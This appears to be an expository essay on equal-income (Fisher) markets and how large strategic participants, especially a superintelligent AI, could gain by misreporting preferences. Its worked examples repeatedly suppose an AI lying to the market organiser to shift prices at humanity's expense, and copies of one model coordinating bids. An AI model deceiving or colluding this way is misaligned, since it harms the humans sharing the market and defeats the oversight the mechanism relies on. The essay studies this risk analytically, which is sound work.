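# Market power in equal-income markets shared by humans and AI

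## The equal-income market and the assumption behind its fairness

An equal-income market is a method for dividing goods that nobody owns yet. An organiser gives every participant the same number of tokens, then looks for prices at which the participants, each spending their tokens on whatever they like best, together buy exactly what there is. Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) and have studied it since the 1970s as a model of fair division. It appeals to them because of a theorem that if every participant treats the prices as given, the way a shopper does in a supermarket, then nobody prefers another participant's share, and no reshuffling of the goods could help one participant without hurting another. The assumption that participants treat prices as given is plausible for one person among millions, but much less plausible for a superintelligent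 AI system, or for many copies of one system acting together, if the system or group accounts for a large part of all spending and can work out in advance how its own behaviour will shift the prices.

Almost all of the theory comes from general economics, and the economists who developed it had human buyers in mind. Very little work deals with humans and AI systems in the same market, so most conclusions about AI come from applying older results.

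### A small example

Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI system have to divide 100 hectares of land and 100 megawatts of electricity. These goods, called the pool, belong to nobody beforehand. An organiser gives each participant 100 tokens, which can only buy goods from the pool, so leftover tokens are worthless. Economists call a market with fixed budgets, a fixed supply and worthless leftover money a Fisher market, after the American economist Irving Fisher, who analysed one in the 1890s. The equal-income market is a Fisher market in which all the budgets are the same.

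To keep the arithmetic easy, let each participant spend a fixed share of its budget on each good, whatever the prices. Ana spends 90 tokens on land and 10 on electricity, and Ben spends 80 and 20. The AI system has more use for electricity than for land, so it spends 30 and 70.

The three therefore spend 200 tokens on land and 100 on electricity. With 100 units of each for sale, the prices have to be 2 tokens per hectare and 1 token per megawatt. At 2.5 tokens per hectare, they would buy only 80 hectares and leave 20 unsold. At 1.6 tokens, they would ask for 125 hectares, 25 more than are for sale. At prices of 2 and 1, Ana gets 45 hectares and 10 megawatts, Ben gets 40 and 20, and the AI gets 15 and 70.

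A bundle's value to a participant is the number of hectares, raised to the power of the fraction of the participant's budget spent on land, multiplied by the number of megawatts, raised to the power of the fraction spent on electricity. Anyone who values bundles this way will spend in exactly the fixed proportions above. The table shows the results, along with the value of a one-third share of everything.

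| Valued by | Ana's bundle | Ben's bundle | The AI's bundle | One third of each good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38.7 | 37.3 | 17.5 | 33.3 |
| Ben | 33.3 | 34.8 | 20.4 | 33.3 |
| The AI | 15.7 | 24.6 | 44.1 | 33.3 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row, because each row shows how one participant ranks the bundles. They can't be used to conclude that the AI is better off than Ben.

Each participant values its own bundle above the other two, so the allocation is envy-free, meaning that no participant prefers another's bundle to its own. The last column shows equal division, which gives each participant the same fraction of every good. A participant's gains from trade are the utility it gets beyond its utility at equal division. Relative to equal division, Ana gains 16 percent, Ben 4 percent, and the AI 32 percent. The AI gains most because its tastes differ most from the others',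 so it mostly buys goods they do not much want.

Equal division is also envy-free, since all the bundles are identical, but it is wasteful. When each holds one third of everything, Ana would give up to nine megawatts per extra hectare in a small trade, while the AI would accept less than half a megawatt per hectare, so both would gain from trading. An allocation is efficient when no reallocation would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

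### Foley's test and Varian's theorem

The economist William Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) dates the formal study of envy to Duncan Foley in 1967. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had devoted a few pages to the same test in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, but Foley made it known. The test was attractive because it needs no common scale of happiness. Each person only has to compare bundles by their own preferences. "Envy" here is a technical word that doesn't imply resentment, and Thomson concedes that a more neutral term might be more accurate.

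Envy is easy to avoid, because dividing the goods equally prevents it. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) addresses the harder problem of avoiding envy while also achieving efficiency. The equal-income market is the simplest way to do both.

Suppose *n* participants have *b* tokens each. At the going prices, each participant buys the bundle it likes best among those that cost at most *b* tokens, and together the bundles use up the pool exactly. Everybody spends the whole budget, because leftover tokens are worthless and everybody would like more of something, so the entire pool costs *n* × *b* tokens.

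Ana does not envy Ben because his bundle cost *b* tokens and she also had *b* tokens. She could have bought his bundle but chose another, so she likes her own at least as well. In the example, his 40 hectares and 20 megawatts cost 80 plus 20 tokens, exactly her budget. The same reasoning applies to any two participants, whatever their tastes.

The same reasoning applies to bundles that nobody holds. Everything together costs *n* × *b*, so a share of one *n*th costs *b*. Everyone could therefore have afforded equal division, and nobody ends up worse off than under it. This guarantee is separate from no-envy, since Thomson points out that an allocation can be envy-free and efficient and still leave someone worse off than equal division would. Each participant could also have afforded the average of what the others got, or any other weighted average of the bundles. Thomson attributes this stronger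 form of the no-envy result to the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm.

The market's division is also efficient. Suppose another division of the same pool made Ben better off and nobody worse off. At the market's prices, Ben's new bundle must cost more than *b*, or he would have bought it in the first place. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least *b*. If Ana's cost less, she could have bought it, spent the change on a little more land, and been happier than with the bundle she chose, which is impossible because she chose her favourite of the bundles she could afford. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than *n* × *b*. But the pool costs *n* × *b* however it is divided, so no such division exists.

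That last argument is the standard proof that competitive markets are efficient. It doesn't require equal budgets, and would still hold if Ana had ten times as many tokens as Ben. Equal budgets also rule out envy.

The proof assumes that suitable prices exist. Thomson gives the usual sufficient conditions: the goods are divisible, participants like having more, and their preferences are convex, meaning roughly that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Varian showed that when preferences are not convex, there may be no allocation that is both envy-free and efficient. The theorem also applies only to goods that already exist, and this limit matters more where AI is concerned. Thomson reports that when participants also produce goods and differ in productivity, envy-free and efficient allocations can fail to exist even under very ordinary assumptions. A superintelligent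 system and a person would differ in productivity about as much as any two parties could, so the result is a better guide to sharing land or sunlight than to sharing what the two sides make.

For the utilities standard in this literature, where doubling a bundle doubles its value, the equal-income market also maximises the product of everyone's utilities, called Nash welfare. In the example, Nash welfare is about 59,000, compared with 37,000 at equal division.

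Other methods can also reach allocations that are envy-free and efficient. Thomson is unenthusiastic about the special merits of the equal-income market and introduces it mainly as a convenient way to show that such allocations exist. He does grant that it has the advantage of needing little information, since participants have to know only the prices and their own tastes. No mechanism that reaches such allocations requires less communication, by a formal measure. This advantage depends on people simply responding to the prices, without reasoning beyond them.

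### Where price-taking enters

Every step of the proof used the same fact about behaviour, that each participant ends up with its true favourite among the bundles it can afford at the given prices. A participant who asks for that bundle and ignores its own effect on prices is a price-taker.

The proof does not depend on where the prices come from. But an organiser running such a market has to calculate the final prices, and can do so only from what the participants disclose. Participants might describe their preferences once and leave a computer to find the prices, or they might say how much they would buy at each of a series of trial prices.

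In the same example, the AI could keep its tastes but tell the organiser that it would like to split its budget evenly, with 50 tokens on land and 50 on electricity. Land would then attract 220 tokens and electricity 80, so the price of a hectare would rise from 2 to 2.2 tokens and the price of a megawatt would fall from 1 to 0.8. Ana and Ben would face different prices without having changed anything, and the good that the AI mainly wants would be a fifth cheaper.

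The AI in this story has made a misreport, which means it has stated false preferences to change prices. Ana and Ben are honest participants, who report their true preferences whatever the others do. Market power is the ability to gain by changing prices through what one reports, buys or holds back. The AI has market power if its misreport leaves it better off, as misreports of this kind often do.

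Varian's theorem still holds in the altered market, but it now applies to the reported preferences. The organiser's computer finds an allocation that is envy-free and efficient for Ana, Ben and an imaginary AI that likes land and electricity equally. The proof no longer establishes whether that allocation is efficient for the two people and the actual AI. An audit wouldn't settle this either, because the only preferences on file are the reported ones, and the allocation is envy-free and efficient by those.

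Economists usually assume this problem away, and in large markets they have a good reason. If the same market had three million participants in the same mix and a pool a million times larger, total spending on electricity would be 100 million tokens. A participant who moved 20 tokens from electricity to land would reduce that to 99,999,980, changing the price by one part in five million. Lying would be pointless, even for a very clever participant. Intelligence helps a participant work out the best misreport, but the influence over prices that makes misreporting useful comes from size.

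The literature tends to treat fairness and strategic behaviour separately. Thomson's survey runs to well over a hundred pages but leaves strategic issues aside because other authors cover them. That is a sensible way to organise a field, but someone who knows the equal-income market only from the fairness literature will have seen it mostly with participants who do not act strategically.

### Dworkin's island auction

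The equal-income market has a second, philosophical origin. In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin published an essay on what it would mean to treat people as equals in the resources they command. In its central example, shipwrecked travellers wash up on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources and no prospect of rescue for years. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything and that they should divide the resources equally. They judge the result by what Dworkin called the envy test, under which a division is not equal if, once it is complete, any of them would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own.

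Dworkin thought a division could pass the envy test and still be unfair. Suppose the person dividing the island's resources manages to turn them all into plovers' eggs and old claret, and gives everyone an identical share. Nobody envies anyone else, but a traveller who hates eggs and claret has a fair complaint, because a different use of the resources would have suited that traveller much better.

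An auction resolves the complaint. Each traveller receives the same number of clamshells, which nobody values for their own sake. Every item on the island is a separate lot, and anyone may ask the auctioneer to split a lot into smaller ones. The auctioneer proposes a price for each lot and adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. Even then, the travellers can change their bids or suggest different lots, and the auction closes only when all of them are satisfied. The outcome passes the envy test because, as in Varian's proof, anyone who wanted another's bundle could have bid for it with the same number of shells.

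Dworkin's auction is an equal-income market, and the clamshells are like the money in a Fisher market, which has no value outside it. Dworkin added an account of why the prices matter morally. The price of a lot reflects how much the other travellers want it, so each person pays for a way of life according to what others give up for it. Because everyone starts with the same number of clamshells, everyone can impose the same total cost on the rest.

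That justification depends on price-taking even more than the proof does. A price measures what a lot is worth to others only if the bids are sincere. A traveller who is the main customer for the island's only freshwater spring might wait to bid until the auctioneer lowers the price. The final price would then understate what the spring was worth to its buyer, but the result would still pass the envy test, because the others could also have bought the spring at the lower price.

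### Proposals for an economy with AI

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, draws on Dworkin's auction. It considers a future in which large numbers of AI agents trade with one another on people's behalf, and some people have much better agents than others. One remedy it discusses is to give every user the same amount of a virtual currency. The agents would use it to bid for resources in a shared pool, which might include computing power, access to proprietary datasets, priority slots for running tasks, and specialised tools. Users might have to give additional approval for high bids.

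In this scheme, agents spend their users' currency and have none of their own, even though Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents working independently of any individual person will eventually outnumber personal assistants. Their envy test also differs slightly from the one in a Fisher market because it counts each user's unspent currency along with their bundle. This makes sense if, as they suggest, the system issues new credits from time to time and saved credits keep some value.

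They acknowledge that more capable agents may devise more effective bidding strategies, in which case equal currency would not produce equal standing. This could mean two things. An agent might understand its user better and so choose a better bundle at the going prices. That is a real advantage, but it is compatible with price-taking, so Varian's theorem still applies. Or an agent might bid so as to change the prices, and then the theorem no longer covers the outcome. They cite a 2025 study in which stronger AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, but it does not quite distinguish between these possibilities, since the assistants negotiated with each other and did not face common prices.

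The other place where equal shares come up is outer space, whose resources are about as close as the real world gets to a pool that nobody owns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, discusses restraining a rush for these resources through outright bans on owning or using them, a requirement of United Nations approval, or widely shared norms. These measures would limit the taking of resources without specifying how to share them. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark that the world is not yet seriously considering how to allocate resources beyond the solar system among people and nation-states.

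In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill asks whether space resources should be divided equally among all people and, if so, how to treat future generations, digital people, and those who do not want to own a distant star system. He says he has no good answers, but he expects the default to be "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company arrives first keeps what it takes. An equal-income market would at least deal with the people who do not want star systems, provided the pool also contained something they did want, since they could spend their tokens on that instead.

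This essay doesn't assign budgets to humans or AIs, but it does show how much that choice matters. MacAskill expects almost all beings in the future to be digital, and notes that if they could vote, their numbers would soon give them almost all the voting power. Likewise, if every digital person received a budget equal to a human's, digital people would end up with nearly all the tokens in the market. Who counts as one participant would then matter more than anything the participants did afterwards.

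The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives a more detailed picture. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It was released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its space governance plan is classed as speculative analysis. According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the plan distributes claims on cosmic resources broadly and then lets holders sell them, including for assets on Earth. The plan also suggests a waiting period before sales and a staged release, with a tenth of the resources distributed now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. The holders in this description are people, and the post mentions no share for AI systems.

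Handing out claims and letting people trade them can be equivalent to handing out tokens. Thomson's definition of the equal-income market uses no tokens. Each participant starts with an equal fraction of the pool, and its budget is the value of that fraction at the market's prices. If everyone in the scenario received an equal claim and could exchange claims only for other claims, price-takers would arrive at Varian's allocation.

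This no longer holds if Earth assets can be traded too. A billionaire then has a larger budget than a farmer, and the farmer could not have bought the billionaire's galaxies, so the reason for not envying them is gone. The critic objects to this result and compares it to the Russian voucher privatisation of the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. The post's remedy is to forbid all transfers. That would protect everyone's share but eliminate all the gains from trade, leaving Ana, Ben and the AI with 33.3 each in the example above. A narrower rule that allowed claims to be traded only for other claims would keep the budgets equal and most of the gains available.

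None of these proposals gives an AI system its own budget, so the example, in which an AI is itself a buyer, goes further than any of them. But an AI could have market power without owning anything. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, every token belongs to a human. If half of those humans relied on the same company's model to bid for them, and its instances coordinated their bids, that model would direct half of all the spending in the market.

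## How a participant gains by misreporting what it wants

In the example with Ana and Ben, the AI gains by falsely claiming that it wants to split its budget evenly. It gets 22.7 hectares and 62.5 megawatts, which it values at 46.1, while it values what it would get by reporting honestly at 44.1. Ana loses about 6 percent of her utility and Ben about 3 percent.

Two buyers are enough to show why this works. From here on, one buyer is the AI and the other is humanity, which acts as one participant with one set of tastes. Each has 10 tokens, half of all the money. Treating several billion people who disagree about most things as one buyer is crude, but it gives the AI plenty of influence over prices and keeps the arithmetic short. The pool holds one unit of electricity and one unit of land, so 0.35 of the land means 35 percent of all the land.

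### When goods can replace each other

*Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with linear values, meaning that each extra bit of a good adds the same utility however much the buyer already has. Here the two buyers are renamed the AI and humanity, and the two goods electricity and land. The AI values all the electricity at 10 and all the land at 3, while humanity values the electricity at 3 and the land at 10. Buyers with linear values spend only on whatever gives them the most utility per token.

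If both are honest, each good costs 10 tokens. The AI buys all the electricity, humanity buys all the land, and each has a utility of 10.

Now suppose the AI claims to value the electricity at 5 and the land at 15. At prices of 10 and 10, both buyers would ask only for land. The organiser has to raise the price of land and lower the price of electricity until the AI, according to its report, is willing to take the electricity. That happens when land costs three times as much as electricity. The buyers have 20 tokens between them, so electricity costs 5 and land costs 15.

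Humanity still prefers land at these prices, because a token spent on land brings it 10/15 = 0.67 units of utility and a token spent on electricity only 3/5 = 0.6. Its 10 tokens now buy two thirds of the land. The AI spends 5 tokens on all the electricity and its other 5 on the remaining third of the land. Its true utility is 10 + 3 × 1/3 = 11, while humanity's has fallen to 6.67.

The AI is the only buyer of electricity, its favourite good, whether or not it reports honestly. When it is honest, it spends its whole budget on electricity. When it feigns interest in land, demand for electricity appears lower and its price falls by half. Humanity still doesn't buy electricity, because land is the better deal for it even at the higher price. The AI then spends the savings on land, humanity's favourite.

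The AI can buy more land when electricity is cheaper, and only humanity's preferences limit how cheap electricity can get. Humanity values land 3.33 times as much as electricity, so it would switch to electricity if land cost more than 3.33 times as much. The AI therefore does best by reporting the same values as humanity, 3 for electricity and 10 for land. Electricity then costs 4.62 tokens and land costs 15.38. The AI buys all the electricity and spends its remaining 5.38 tokens on 0.35 of the land, for a utility of 11.05. Humanity gets the other 0.65 of the land, for a utility of 6.5.

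At exactly these prices humanity is indifferent between the two goods, so the organiser has to decide who gets which. Adsul and colleagues assume that the organiser breaks such ties by giving every buyer its best outcome whenever it can do so for all of them at once. It can here, because humanity is no worse off if the AI gets the electricity. An AI that didn't want to rely on this tie-breaking rule could report 3.01 and 10 and do almost as well.

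The AI loses heavily, however, if it misreports too much. If it reports 2 and 10, humanity appears to have the stronger taste for electricity, so humanity gets all the electricity and 0.35 of the land. The AI gets the other 0.65 of the land, which is worth 1.95 to it, less than a fifth of what it gets by being honest. To copy humanity's values safely, the AI has to know them quite precisely. But the more cautious report of 5 and 15 gets it nearly all of the gain, so moderately good information would be enough.

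### When buyers spend fixed shares

Linear values are an extreme case, because buyers spend their whole budget on one good unless the prices leave them exactly indifferent. Ana, Ben and the AI in the earlier example instead had what economists call Cobb-Douglas preferences, meaning they spent a fixed share of their budgets on each good. Suppose the AI's true preference is to spend 80% of its budget on electricity and 20% on land, and humanity's is the reverse.

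The price of each good is the total number of tokens the two buyers spend on it, and each buyer gets a share of the good equal to its share of that spending. Utilities follow the same formula as before, but with powers of 0.8 and 0.2, so a buyer that owned everything would have a utility of 1. The table shows what happens as the AI changes its report while humanity reports honestly.

| Tokens the AI claims it would spend (electricity, land) | Prices (electricity, land) | The AI's share of electricity | The AI's share of land | The AI's utility | Humanity's utility |
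|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 (honest) | 10, 10 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 7, 3 | 9, 11 | 0.778 | 0.273 | 0.631 | 0.574 |
| 6, 4 | 8, 12 | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| 5, 5 | 7, 13 | 0.714 | 0.385 | 0.631 | 0.528 |
| 2, 8 (copying humanity) | 4, 16 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The best report is 6 and 4. It gives the AI three quarters of the electricity and a third of the land, raises its utility by about 5 percent, and costs humanity about 10 percent. To check that no report in between does better, let *a* be the fraction of its budget that the AI claims it would spend on electricity. It gets *a*/(*a* + 0.2) of the electricity and (1 − *a*)/(1.8 − *a*) of the land. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of its utility to zero gives

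*a*(*a* + 0.2) = (1 − *a*)(1.8 − *a*),

which simplifies to 3*a* = 1.8, so *a* = 0.6.

An honest AI supplies 8 of the 10 tokens spent on electricity, so its own spending largely sets the price. Moving one of those tokens to land lowers its share of the electricity from 8/10 to 7/9, a loss of less than 3 percent, and raises its share of the land from 2/10 to 3/11, a gain of more than a third. Even though the AI cares four times as much about electricity, the switch raises its utility by 4 percent. Moving a second token adds only about 1 percent more, and moving a third lowers its utility.

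Copying humanity's report was the AI's best lie with linear values, but here it would reduce the AI's utility by about 17 percent. The AI would get half of everything, but it would have to give up electricity to get land, which it never did with linear values. How far an AI should misstate what it wants therefore depends on how easily the goods can replace each other for both buyers.

### How large the gain can be

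The incentive ratio measures how much a participant can gain by misreporting what it wants. It is the highest value, across all markets of a given type, of the utility a participant gets from its best misreport divided by the utility it gets from being honest, with everyone else's reports held fixed. If the ratio is 1, no participant in those markets can gain by misreporting.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, proved that the incentive ratio in a Fisher market is 2 for linear values, about 1.445 for Cobb-Douglas preferences, and 2 for Leontief preferences, where buyers need goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. For each type, they found markets in which a liar can get arbitrarily close to the limit. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* that the limit of 2 for linear values also applies when all budgets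 are equal.

The proof for linear values limits the gain from lying by calculating what the liar's new bundle would have cost at the prices under honest reporting. At those prices, an honest buyer already gets the most utility possible per token. So if the new bundle would have cost at most two budgets, it can be worth at most twice as much to the buyer as the honest one.

At the honest prices, the goods the liar ends up holding would have cost at most two budgets. These goods fall into two groups, those the lie made cheaper and the rest. The rest kept their price or became dearer, so at the honest prices the liar's holdings of them would have cost no more than it actually paid, which is at most one budget. When the prices of the cheaper goods fall, the other buyers spend at least as much on them as before, so the liar's own spending on them must fall by at least the drop in their total price.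 The liar's holdings of the cheaper goods, valued at the honest prices, are therefore worth no more than it spent on those goods when it was honest, which is again at most one budget.

In the linear example, the AI's best lie gets it all the electricity and 0.35 of the land. At the honest prices of 10 for each good, this would have cost 13.5 tokens, 35 percent more than the 10 the AI has. Its utility rises by only 10.5 percent because the extra goods are all land, which it values less than electricity.

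In the markets where a liar nearly doubles its utility, the liar has hardly any money. Suppose a participant has 1 percent of all the tokens and gets 99 times as much utility from all the land as from all the electricity. If it reports its values honestly, it spends its whole budget buying all the electricity, because everyone else values electricity even less relative to land. If it reports the same values as the others instead, all the electricity costs it only a hundredth of its budget. It can spend the rest on land, which brings its utility to 1.98 times the honest level. It can gain this much despite its small budget because it is the only buyer of electricity.

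Chen and colleagues also showed that, for a class of preferences that includes linear ones, misreporting can multiply a buyer's utility by at most 2 minus the buyer's share of all the money. For an AI with half the money, the limit is 1.5. They explain that the limit is lower for richer buyers because a rich buyer already has most of what it wants.

*Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) gives an example that can get arbitrarily close to this limit. In a version with the AI and humanity, the AI values electricity and land equally, and humanity wants only land. If both report honestly, the AI gets the electricity and humanity gets the land. If the AI pretends that electricity is almost worthless to it, the price of electricity falls to almost nothing. The AI still gets all the electricity, because humanity wants none, and can spend nearly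 all its tokens on half the land. The AI's utility rises by half, and humanity's falls by half.

If a buyer with Cobb-Douglas preferences exaggerates the fraction of its budget it would spend on a good, its share of that good grows by at most the same factor. A buyer that truly spends a fraction *w* on a good can claim at most the whole budget, so its share can grow by a factor of at most 1/*w*, which multiplies its utility by at most (1/*w*)^*w*. This is largest when *w* is 1/*e*, about 0.37, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, so misreporting can multiply the buyer's utility by at most *e*^(1/*e*), or about 1.445. Spreading the exaggeration over several goods does not raise this limit. To come close to it, the buyer must also lose almost nothing on the goods it neglects, which requires that nobody else wants them.

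Leontief preferences need a different argument, because the other buyers no longer switch to goods that become cheaper. Chen and colleagues showed that the worst case always occurs with two buyers and two goods, and then solved that case directly. Suppose the AI needs two units of electricity for each unit of land, and humanity needs the opposite. If both are honest, the AI gets two thirds of the electricity and one third of the land, and humanity gets the rest. Now suppose the AI claims to need three units of electricity for every two of land. Land becomes so scarce that it costs 20 tokens, while electricity is free. Each buyer gets half the land, but the AI gets three quarters of the electricity. The AI gains 12.5 percent and humanity loses 25 percent. The AI can't use a quarter of its land, because it doesn't have enough electricity to go with it.

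These limits don't hold for all preferences. Chen and colleagues describe a buyer who wants one good intensely up to a certain amount, after which a little more of it is worth no more than any other good. Land for growing food might be like that for humanity. If the liar pushes up the price of that good, the other buyer pays the higher price and buys nothing else, so the liar can buy everything else cheaply. A liar with a tenth of the money can gain at least a factor of five this way, and the factor grows without limit as the liar's budget shrinks. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2018) shows that gains can also be unlimited when participants bring their own goods to market.

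Chen and colleagues still find the limits reassuring. A liar has to know everyone else's preferences and budgets and then find the best misreport, and they expect that most people won't go to so much trouble for a modest gain. Huang and colleagues argue similarly, and add that real people are not perfectly rational and have ethical reasons to be honest. These arguments are reasonable for people but weaker for a superintelligent AI, which could do the calculation with almost no effort and would have scruples only if its developers had succeeded in instilling them.

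Simulations by Chen and colleagues don't settle the matter either. The researchers generated random markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, tried 1,000 random misreports in each, and never saw a gain above 15 percent. But random misreports will usually miss the most profitable one, and a buyer among ten or more has less influence than one with half the money.

A limit on how much a participant can gain by misreporting does not limit the harm to others. In the linear example, the AI gains 10.5 percent and humanity loses 35 percent.

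### When both sides misreport

So far, we have assumed that humanity reports its preferences honestly. If it misreports too, the reports may settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no participant can gain by changing its own report alone. Brânzei, Chen and colleagues proved in *The Fisher Market Game* that such equilibria exist for linear, Cobb-Douglas and Leontief preferences under mild conditions. For Cobb-Douglas preferences, the main condition is that at least two buyers want each good. If only one buyer wants a good, that buyer can always gain a little by claiming to want it even less, so it has no best report.

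The table shows how each buyer's utility in the three examples differs from its utility when both are honest.

| Preferences | The AI lies, humanity is honest | Both lie, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | AI +10.5%, humanity −35% | Anything from AI +10.5%, humanity −35% to AI −35%, humanity +10.5% |
| Cobb-Douglas | AI +5%, humanity −10% | AI −4%, humanity −4% |
| Leontief | AI +12.5%, humanity −25% | AI −25%, humanity −25% |

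In the Cobb-Douglas example, the AI claims that it would spend two thirds of its budget on electricity, and humanity claims that it would spend two thirds on land. The effects of the two lies on prices cancel out, returning them to 10 and 10, so nobody could detect the misreporting from prices alone. But the AI gets two thirds of the electricity instead of the 0.8 it should have, and humanity has the same shortfall of land. Both would gain by trading afterwards. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side is better off lying whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither lied.

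The outcome is even worse in the Leontief example, where both buyers claim to need equal amounts of electricity and land. Each gets half of both, just as they would from an equal division without a market. *The Fisher Market Game* shows that with two Leontief buyers, neither does better in any equilibrium than if both had been honest.

With linear values, lying doesn't waste anything, but it makes the outcome unpredictable. Adsul and colleagues proved that when there are two buyers, both submit the same report in every equilibrium. That report can be the AI's true values, humanity's true values, or a blend of the two, which in the example means anything from 10 and 3 to 3 and 10. If both report humanity's values, the AI gets 11.05 and humanity gets 6.5. If both report the AI's values, the AI gets 6.5 and humanity gets 11.05. If both claim to like the two goods equally, each gets 10, the same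 as if they had been honest. These outcomes are all efficient, so moving from one to another always helps one side at the other's expense. Adsul and colleagues also proved that a mediator who privately advises each buyer what to report couldn't make both better off.

Honest reporting serves humanity poorly in this game. If humanity reports its true values, 3 and 10, and the AI copies them, they reach the AI's favourite equilibrium. Humanity gets 6.5 and can't improve on that by changing its report afterwards. But if humanity could commit in advance to reporting 10 and 3, the AI's true values, the AI could do no better than report the same, and humanity would get 11.05. An organised bloc might manage that, but billions of separate people would find it hard to agree on a lie and stick to it. Velez (2015), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market*, found a similar pattern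 when participants divide indivisible objects and money. Strategic participants settle on the outcomes that suit them best at the expense of sincere ones, who still keep some protection.

With more than two buyers, an equilibrium can be inefficient even when values are linear. In another example from Adsul and colleagues, one buyer has half the money and two smaller buyers with identical tastes have a quarter each. In one equilibrium, the small buyers pretend to have opposite tastes, and the large buyer gets a utility of 6.75. In another, the small buyers get the same utility, but the large buyer gets 7.5.

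### The same lies in bargaining

Economists had studied this kind of lying decades earlier in bargaining theory. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility over what each would get if the talks failed. The equal-income market in the examples above maximises the same product, with failure counting as zero utility for both sides. Two people who can lie to an arbitrator using Nash's rule are therefore in much the same position as two buyers who can lie to the market's organiser.

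*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies two people dividing a single good. Both want as much of it as possible, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two people's utility gains, gives less to the more risk-averse person because a larger share adds little to that person's utility. Each bargainer therefore does best to claim to be as indifferent to risk as the rules permit, whatever the other does, and they end up with half each. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example in which the more risk-averse of two honest bargainers would get only a third of everything. When both can lie, that bargainer gets half, so lying makes the result more equal here.

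An equal-income market would split a single good equally whatever the buyers' attitudes to risk, because those attitudes don't affect what they buy. Buyers can still gain by lying about how much of one good they would give up for another. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, allowed such lies with any number of goods. He proved that for a class of bargaining rules including Nash's, every "constrained" equal-income market outcome for the true preferences is an equilibrium of the game in which participants can misreport their preferences.

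Two liars need not end up where two honest buyers would, because Sobel's theorem covers lopsided outcomes as well as the honest one. In a "constrained" market outcome, no buyer may ask for more of a good than there is. In the linear example, at prices of 4.62 for electricity and 15.38 for land, an honest AI would want more than two units of electricity, but only one exists. If it may ask for only one, it buys that and spends the rest of its tokens on land, which gives it 0.35 of the land and a utility of 11.05. The AI's most profitable lie therefore leads to one of Sobel's constrained market outcomes, as do all the other equilibria in this example.

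Gómez, too, found many equilibria when he dropped the rule that bargainers must claim to be risk-averse. In his example, the more risk-averse bargainer could end up with anything from a quarter to a half of the goods. A bargainer who could credibly commit first could choose among these outcomes.

### How much welfare is lost

The result can be hard to predict when everyone lies, so Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta studied how bad it can get. They used Nash welfare, measured as the *n*th root of the product of the *n* participants' values for what they receive. This is an average that doesn't grow with the number of participants. They proved that with linear values and equal budgets, the average in any equilibrium of the lying game is at least half what it would be if everyone were honest. In the linear example, it falls from 10 to about 8.5 in the worst equilibrium.

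In the proof, each participant that lies has an alternative. It could report its true values for the goods it would receive if everyone were honest, and claim no interest in anything else. This would raise some prices, but by no more than its own budget in total, since nobody else adds money to the goods that become more expensive. Its honest bundle would therefore cost at most one budget more than it does at current prices. The honest bundles together make up the whole pool, which at current prices costs exactly as much as all the budgets combined, so the participants' costs under this alternative add up to at most two budgets per participant. A participant whose honest bundle would cost three budgets could afford a third of it, so in equilibrium it must already be doing at least that well. On average, then, participants would get at most twice their current utility if everyone were honest.

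Because the guarantee covers only the average, one participant can lose much more than half while others lose nothing. The guarantee is also much weaker for Leontief preferences, where Nash welfare can fall by a factor as large as the number of participants. That maximum is still only two for the AI and humanity, but it would be a thousand in a market with a thousand separate buyers.

Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta also constructed linear markets in which misreporting lowers Nash welfare by a factor of nearly 1.445. Each participant has one good that it mainly wants. About 37 percent of the participants want nothing else, so they have nothing to gain from lying. Nearly all the others have a tiny interest in the goods that these participants want. They pretend to care much less about the goods they mainly want, get them cheaply, and spend the savings on the honest participants' goods. The honest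 participants end up with about 37 percent of the utility they would have had if everyone were honest. The liars' utility barely changes, since the extra goods they bought are worth almost nothing to them.

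## What the honest side keeps and what it loses

When the AI tells its most profitable lie in the linear example, humanity's utility falls from 10 to 6.5. Humanity would also get 6.5 from half of the electricity and half of the land, so the lie eliminates its entire gain from trade. No lie could reduce humanity's utility further, because an honest participant in an equal-income market never does worse than under equal division, however others misreport. An honest participant also never envies anyone.

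### The guarantee

Suppose one of *n* participants, Ana, reports honestly, while the others may lie and coordinate their reports. The pool still costs as much as all the equal budgets combined, so Ana can afford either one *n*th of everything or any other participant's bundle, as in Varian's proof. Because her report is true, the organiser gives her the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. She therefore likes it at least as much as equal division or anyone else's bundle.

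Whether Ana envies Ben depends only on Ana's preferences, so the no-envy part of Varian's theorem requires only Ana to be honest. Efficiency depends on everyone's preferences, so the proof of that part fails if even one participant lies.

A liar can change the price of any one good but not the price of all the goods together. If land becomes more expensive, other goods must become cheaper by the same total amount, so an equal share of everything still costs one budget.

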